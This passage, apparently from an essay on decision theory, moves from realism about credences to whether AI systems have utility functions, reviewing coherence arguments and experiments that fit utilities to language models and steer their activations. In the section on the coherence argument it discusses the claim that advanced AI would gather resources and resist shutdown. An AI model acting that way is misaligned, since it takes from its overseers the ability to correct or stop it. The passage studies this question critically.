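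This objection works against a realist who keeps only the order. It is weaker against a constructivist who wants only a compact record of choices, because that record doesn't include how long someone takes to decide.

### Three kinds of realism

In the draft paper *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, Elliott (2026) offers realists a way to accept Zynda's example without accepting his conclusion. Elliott distinguishes three views about when two sets of numbers represent the same credences.

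Numerical realism allows at most one correct set of numbers, so if Ann's credence in dry weather is 0.8, it cannot also be 8 on another scale. Elliott thinks newcomers to decision theory often assume this, perhaps because they imagine people calculating with explicit probabilities. But credences are not themselves numbers. He suggests they are probably patterns of connections in the brain, which we identify by how they usually relate to evidence and behaviour.

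Under scalar realism, we can multiply all the credences by the same positive number, much as we can measure length in metres or inches. This multiplies every expected utility by that number, so the ranking of options stays the same. But scalar realists say 9p + 1 describes a different mind because, as Ann's bet showed, we cannot replace p with it and keep the rule.

Under structural realism, which Elliott defends, we can also change the rule, as long as we preserve the structure. He compares credence with length. A 2-metre plank laid end to end with a 3-metre plank measures 5 metres, because lengths in metres add. If we instead record each length as 10 to the power of its length in metres, the planks measure 100 and 1,000, and together they measure 100,000. We now have to multiply where we used to add, but the planks haven't changed. We would also have to rewrite physical laws such as Hooke's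 law, which makes the force on a spring proportional to the distance stretched. A distance of zero becomes 1 on the new scale, so the old formula would wrongly give a force on a spring at rest.

Zynda's numbers are another format of this kind. To get the credence that one of two mutually exclusive events happens, we add their credences and subtract 1. For Ann, 2.8 + 8.2 − 1 = 10, the value for certainty. We could also use 10 to the power of p as the credence, raise each credence to the power of the utility, and multiply the results. The bet would then score 1,000,000 and the gift 100,000.

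Elliott's test for sameness of structure applies to whole theories rather than to one agent's choices. In expected utility theory, credences and utilities are separate factors, so any credences can be combined with any utilities. To pass, a restatement of the theory must convert each factor separately, using one rule for all its numbers, and must preserve the resulting preferences for *every* combination of credences and utilities. Zynda's version passes because it converts a probability of 0.2 into 2.8 whichever event it belongs to, leaves utilities unchanged, and gives the right preferences for any agent who maximizes expected utility.

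### The same choices from different minds

Other versions fail the test. Suppose Ben has the same preferences as Ann but thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely. His utilities are state-dependent, so the value of an outcome to him depends on the weather. To find utilities that give him Ann's choices, we multiply each of Ann's utilities by her probability for the state divided by his. The factor is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 for rain and 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 for dry weather.

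| | Rain | Dry | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben's credence | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| His utility for the bet | −4 | 16 | 6 |
| His utility for the gift | 2 | 8 | 5 |

Every option has the same expected utility for Ben as for Ann, because the difference in their utilities cancels the difference in their credences. Yet Ann thinks rain is unlikely and values the gift equally in any weather, whereas Ben thinks rain is as likely as not and values everything four times as much when it is dry. We could even give Ben a credence of 0.9 in rain and adjust his utilities to fit, so the two needn't agree about which event is more probable. Savage's theorem would assign both of them Ann's probabilities, because it assumes that an outcome has the same value in every state.

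No fixed conversion turns Ann's utilities and credences into Ben's. Her utility of 5 for the gift becomes 2 in one state and 8 in the other, while her credences of 0.2 and 0.8 both become 0.5. Elliott concludes that the state-dependent version describes a different psychology. His conclusion assumes a natural way of matching the two theories' outcomes. He allows that artificial matchings might give a different answer, but regards them as formal curiosities if they make no psychological sense.

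A similar issue arises in rank-dependent theories, where a separate attitude to risk affects how much weight an agent gives to its credences. Suppose Cara's credences are the squares of Ann's probabilities, so her credence in dry weather is 0.64. Suppose also that her attitude to risk turns every credence into its square root. The value of the bet to Cara is the worse result, −10, plus the possible improvement of 20 weighted by the square root of 0.64. That is −10 + 0.8 × 20 = 6, the same as for Ann.

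On the standard interpretation, Cara is less confident than Ann that the weather will be dry but gives extra weight to the chance of a good result, while Ann is neutral about risk. One could also say that p measures two things together, Cara's credences and her attitude to risk. In that case 0.64 is only one of the two parts, and the rank-dependent version describes Cara in more detail than p does. On either reading, the rank-dependent version is not just Ann's psychology in another notation.

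The next table shows which versions each view treats as restatements of Ann's psychology. Numerical realism accepts none of them.

| Version | Credence in rain | Credence in dry weather | Scalar realism | Structural realism | Constructivism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10p | 2 | 8 | same | same | same |
| 9p + 1 | 2.8 | 8.2 | different | same | same |
| 10 to the power of p | 1.58 | 6.31 | different | same | same |
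| Rank-dependent (Cara) | 0.04 | 0.64 | different | different | same |
| State-dependent (Ben) | 0.5 | 0.5 | different | different | same |

### What Elliott's account changes

Elliott's account provides an answer to one part of the 2011 paper. Meacham and Weisberg argued that anyone who treats p and f(p) = 1/(1 − p) − 2 as two notations for the same state of mind must give up everything except the order of the credences. Elliott denies this. Adding lengths in metres is meaningful even though lengths on the multiplicative scale don't add. Similarly, a realist can accept 9p + 1 as another notation for credences, and f(p) too except for its infinite value at certainty, and still hold that Ann thinks dry weather *much* likelier than rain. Comparisons between people also become possible on the further assumption that certainty marks the same point on everyone's scale.

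This doesn't save Christensen's argument that credences ought to be probabilities. Cara's credences satisfy Informed Preference without being probabilities, and on the standard interpretation they belong to a different mind. Christensen would therefore need another reason to rule them out.

Elliott's test also applies to the agent who averaged the logarithms of sums of money and the one who took geometric means. Taking logarithms converts the second agent's utilities into the first's, and the two agents have the same preferences whatever the probabilities are. So by this test they have the same structure, and a realist who thinks they value money differently must find the difference in something other than how they form preferences. No such conversion is possible for the agent with the look-up table, because it has no separate credences and utilities.

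Elliott agrees that having certain credences takes more than having preferences that fit them, so Holmes is still a counterexample to inferring his state of mind from his choices. Ben is harder to dismiss than Holmes because his case doesn't involve a blow to the head. Like Ann, he combines his credences and utilities by taking expectations, and Meacham and Weisberg suggest that real people may have state-dependent utilities like his. An observer would need other evidence to tell Ben from Ann, such as what each of them says about the chance of rain.

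## Do AI systems have utility functions?

Many researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing harm, have expected advanced systems to behave as expected utility maximizers whatever their designers intend. The usual reason is the coherence argument. It concerns dominated strategies, which are worse than some other available strategy in at least one respect the agent cares about and better in none. The traveller who pays for three swaps and ends up with the original ticket to Amsterdam has followed one. Thornley (2023), writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems*, sets out the argument in roughly these steps:

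1. Unless an agent fits the description of an expected utility maximizer, it is liable to pursue dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So they will fit the description of an expected utility maximizer.
4. So they will pursue goals, and will probably gather resources and resist shutdown in order to achieve them.

The move from step 3 to step 4 assumes that if a description fits an agent, the agent has a corresponding goal inside it. Meacham and Weisberg found this gap in the argument from representation theorems.

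### Any behaviour maximizes some utility function

Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, objects to this move. Whatever an agent does, we can find a utility function that it maximizes. We assign utilities to histories, which are complete records of what the agent has observed and done, instead of to things like tickets or money. We add 1 for each action that matches what the agent would do after the history so far, and 0 for any other action, so no other behaviour can score higher.

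Suppose a booking program makes the traveller's three swaps at $10 each, and the offers stop if it refuses one.

| History | Final ticket | Fees | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses the first swap | Amsterdam | $0 | 0 |
| Swaps once, then refuses | Bangkok | $10 | 1 |
| Swaps twice, then refuses | Cardiff | $20 | 2 |
| Swaps three times | Amsterdam | $30 | 3 |

If the program's preferences depend only on the ticket and the money, and it prefers more money to less, its behaviour makes no sense. If we instead assign utilities to whole histories, losing $30 can be the best possible result. Such preferences are sometimes plausible. As Grace (2021) points out in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, someone who flies to Paris and back also pays to end up where they started, and may have wanted the trip itself.

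Shah applies the construction to a robot that only twitches and to an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A". Neither has a goal in the ordinary sense. The robot might contain an accurate model of the world that has no effect on its movements, so intelligence alone doesn't guarantee goals. Shah agrees that nobody would build such a machine, but that makes the case for expecting goals depend on what people choose to build rather than on coherence. But Shah would usually expect a system that contained an explicit utility function to pursue goals, because the function would have to be fairly simple.

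The construction may work only because the test is so easy to pass. A utility function that values every history equally also fits any behaviour, because it makes every behaviour optimal. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, therefore ask when a system's behaviour is the *only* optimal one. In their model, a system receives an input and produces an output at each step, and its policy specifies how it would respond to every possible sequence of inputs. An observer attributes to the system a belief about which environment it is in and the goal of triggering a success signal at least once.

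*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) proves that a policy is uniquely optimal for some combination of goal and environment if and only if it is deterministic. For any deterministic policy, we can imagine an environment in which any departure from it makes success permanently impossible. A policy that randomizes can't be uniquely optimal, because it is a mixture of deterministic policies that would do just as well. So a vending machine that releases a drink whenever someone inserts a coin behaves like an ideally rational agent that believes doing anything else would make success permanently impossible.

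This theorem concerns the probability of one success, not expected utility, and it starts from behaviour instead of preferences. It also determines much less than the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, since the same policy can fit very different goals and beliefs. McGregor and colleagues doubt that beliefs like the vending machine's would ever usefully explain a real agent, but their framework cannot yet rank explanations by usefulness. Until it can, finding that a system's behaviour is optimal for something does not distinguish agents from vending machines.

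### Pressure towards coherence

Grace accepts that any behaviour fits some utility function, but argues that coherence could still make goal-directed behaviour more likely. Her main point is that an agent can look coherent to an observer while its behaviour conflicts with its own preferences. In her example, an assistant program agrees to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user ends up paying $6 for a membership without the extra classes.

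If the program really values the user's money, it has a reason to revise its preferences, even though an observer could suppose that it wanted exactly this sequence of purchases. Its designers also have a reason to revise them, and less wasteful programs may outcompete it. Grace expects such revisions to make what the program already wanted more consistent, rather than give it a preference for odd sequences of events. She thinks greater coherence will usually make agents more goal-directed, because an agent that works against itself has less effect on the world.

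This reply requires realism about preferences, because the program is incoherent only if something in it values money independently of the purchases it makes. Grace defends the distinction by comparing two couples in parked cars, one happy to sit there and the other deadlocked over whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Both cars are stationary, but the second is more likely to drive off later. She concedes that coherence arguments don't obviously apply to a system that has only tendencies to behave in certain ways. She also leaves open how strong the pressure toward coherence is, and notes that humans still make the inconsistent choices in Allais's problem. If her argument is right, systems that already have something like preferences are more likely to have goals, so its relevance to AI depends on whether AI systems have such preferences.

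### Can an incoherent agent avoid losses?

Thornley rejects the first step of the coherence argument. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker show that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms can be represented as maximizing expected utility, but they don't show that an agent loses anything by violating those axioms. Dutch book arguments involve a guaranteed loss, but for agents whose credences break the laws of probability, and they place no constraint on preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest to supporting the step because it shows that undominated policies maximize expected utility, but it assumes that the agent's preferences satisfy Completeness and Transitivity.

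Anyone who wants to establish Completeness must therefore argue for it separately. Suppose an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and adding a dollar to either one wouldn't change this. Thornley calls this attitude a preferential gap, and it violates Completeness. It differs from indifference, because an indifferent agent would prefer whichever item came with the extra dollar. An agent with a preferential gap might swap the egg for the album, and then the album for the egg minus a dollar, which would be a dominated strategy.

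But the agent's preferences don't force it to make the last swap. Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing anything the agent likes less than an option it has already turned down. An agent that has given up the egg would then refuse the egg minus a dollar and keep the album. Thornley proves that this policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices.

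Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent defender of the coherence argument, replied that Thornley had confused representation theorems with coherence theorems. Unlike a representation theorem, a coherence theorem shows that an agent incurs a penalty for breaking the axioms. In the coherence theorem Yudkowsky then sketched, an agent with cyclic preferences loses money on its swaps, as the traveller did. If an agent has no preference between two goods, it has no reason to object to swapping them in either direction, so we can choose whichever direction helps to complete a cycle. This is supposed to establish Transitivity and Completeness, after which the complete class theorem is supposed to supply the rest of the argument.

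The distinction is correct, but the argument for Completeness assumes that the agent accepts every swap when it has no preference between the options. An agent that follows Thornley's policy refuses the swap that would close the cycle. Yudkowsky also asked for an example of a powerful system that shapes the future, avoids dominated strategies and doesn't look like a maximizer. Thornley's agent shows that avoiding dominated strategies doesn't require complete preferences, but it is not a powerful system.

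Other critics pointed out that an agent following this policy may look as if its preferences were complete, since its earlier choices settle its later ones. But its choices can fit complete preferences within one series of trades and still not fit them across several. The agent might keep the album when offered the egg plus a dollar if it starts with the album, yet keep the egg when offered the album plus a dollar if it starts with the egg. To fit both choices, the album would have to be worth at least as much as the egg plus a dollar, and the egg at least as much as the album plus a dollar, which is impossible if a dollar has any value. Completeness can therefore fail even if preferences are dispositions to choose.

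Utilities over histories would fit both choices, because the histories begin differently, but they would fit any other choices too. To predict anything, the coherence argument has to restrict what the agent cares about, for example to the objects it ends up with, and the theorems don't supply that restriction. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, likewise conclude that expected utility theory reveals little about how AI systems will behave. They suggest instead studying the systems' mechanisms and the economic and evolutionary pressures on them.

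### Fitting utilities to language models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 existing language models for utilities in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked each model which of two outcomes it would prefer, presenting each pair in both orders. They then calculated the model's fitted utilities, which are the numbers that best predict its recorded choices.

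Since a model may answer the same question differently each time, the method gives each outcome a bell curve of utilities with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the probability is Φ(1), or about 84%.

The fitted utilities predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones. In the largest models, preferences were cyclic in fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Some rankings were disturbing. For example, the utilities fitted to OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese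 life.

Choices between guaranteed outcomes can reveal a consistent ranking, but not whether a model maximizes *expected* utility. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also asked models about lotteries. They found that the fitted utility of a lottery was closer to its expected utility in larger models, and concluded that value systems have emerged in language models in a meaningful sense.

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) show why a utility model's good fit needs careful interpretation. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every token a score and picks one with probability proportional to exp(score / temperature), where temperature controls how random the output is. They prove that this rule is equivalent to adding a certain kind of random noise to each score and picking the highest total, which economists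 call a random utility model.

If a model must answer A or B, the scores it assigns to the two letters act as utilities by construction. When A's score is 1 higher and the temperature is 1, the model picks A over B 73% of the time. The same relationship between scores and choices would hold for an untrained model with random weights. Any single set of scores is also transitive, so informative tests have to compare answers to different questions.

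Buchanan and Foster asked 12 models to choose between investment portfolios by replying with a single letter, without reasoning first. When one portfolio had higher returns and lower risk than another, all 12 favoured it, and their rankings of three portfolios were consistent in 86% to 100% of tests. Yet when options A and B were the same portfolio, nine models put more than 95% of the probability on one letter, on average. Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both others also changed the odds between the original two. Google's Gemma 4 had the lowest score on this test, which corresponds to a fifteenfold change in the odds.

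Buchanan and Foster found that the rankings were consistent after they averaged out the effect of position. Mazeika and colleagues also averaged over both orders of presenting the options, so a fitted utility can be more stable than the answers it is based on. Numerical utilities require both the order and the strength of a model's preferences to be stable. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order is fairly stable but the strength is not.

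### Whether preferred outcomes motivate a model

If fitted utilities measure something that motivates a model, they should affect more than its answers to questions about preferences. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this on seven models. They fitted utilities to each model's choices between policies and between saving the lives of different nationalities, religious groups and animal species. The utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting.

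The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and translated Chinese into English. Each prompt described a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Zhou and Ackerman ran each task twice, once with an outcome from the top third of the model's own ranking and once with one from the bottom third. Three other language models judged the 8,400 pairs of entries without seeing the promised outcomes. In further comparisons, Zhou and Ackerman changed other parts of the prompt.

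| Change to the prompt | Compared with | Win rate, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome | Dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Direct exhortation to do well | No exhortation | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator | "Skilled" writer or translator | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

A win rate of 50% means the change made no difference, and the 51.2% for preferred outcomes is within the margin of error. Exhortation improved the models' work, so they weren't already doing their best. They also didn't ignore the promised outcomes altogether, because harmful ones made their work worse. But that effect may come from training against assisting with harm, so it doesn't show that the models weigh outcomes by their fitted utilities.

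This is evidence against a version of realism in which fitted utilities work as general motives, but weaker evidence against the view that the models have preferences at all. A translator might care which charity a sponsor supports and still translate equally well for any of them. The models may also not have treated the sponsor as real. The experiment does show that, at least for these tasks, we can't infer from an orderly ranking that a model will work harder for whatever it ranks highly.

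### An internal direction that controls choices

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemma-3-27B and Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-122B choose which of two tasks to complete, and fitted utilities to the choices. A language model's internal state as it processes text consists of numbers called activations. The researchers searched for a direction in these activations, meaning a weighted sum of them, that would predict the fitted utility of each task.

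The predictions for new tasks correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen, where 1 would be perfect. They were better than predictions from a separate model that encoded only the text of the tasks. Gilg and colleagues then added the direction to Gemma's activations for one task and subtracted it for the other. Depending on the strength and sign of the change, the probability that Gemma chose the first task ranged from about 1% to about 99%. A random direction of the same size had no effect.

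Gemma seems to have the kind of internal state that realism about utility requires. The experiment gives some reason to think that Gemma forms an overall evaluation before it chooses, whereas Thoma saw no reason to think that people do. The evidence also goes beyond what any representation theorem could provide, because Gilg and colleagues changed the state and observed the effect. The case is weaker for Qwen. Their predictions were better for Qwen than for Gemma, but changing Qwen's activations in the same way had no comparable effect.

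Which tasks score higher on the direction depends on the persona, or character, the model is playing. When Gemma played its usual helpful assistant, harmful tasks scored an average of 4.52 points below harmless ones. When the prompt told it to play an evil character, they scored 1.15 points above. The text-only comparison model still scored harmful tasks lower. Gilg and colleagues found the direction using the assistant's choices, but it also controlled the choices of six other personas, moving them from about 5% to about 95% on average.

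Gemma therefore appears to reuse part of the same machinery to evaluate options for characters with conflicting preferences. These evaluations may be real, as realists claim, but they don't form one fixed utility function for the model. They may not be a single quantity, since Gilg and colleagues found several independent directions that predicted the assistant's preferences.

These results are compatible with Zhou and Ackerman's. An internal evaluation could determine which task a model picks without affecting how well it performs an assigned task. The studies also used different models and different kinds of outcome.

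Neither experiment tests whether a model computes expected utility. Gilg and colleagues offered tasks that the model could choose to do, so there were no probabilities to weight. Zhou and Ackerman varied which outcome would follow a win, but not the chance of winning. Mazeika and colleagues used lotteries, but their evidence was a pattern in the models' answers, and a model could produce the same pattern without computing expected utility, for example by ranking gambles by their geometric mean.

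A more direct test would combine lotteries with an intervention like the one on Gemma. Suppose raising a model's internal evaluation of an outcome by 10 units raised its evaluation of a 20% chance of that outcome by 2 units and its evaluation of an 80% chance by 8 units. This would be evidence that the model weights values by probabilities.
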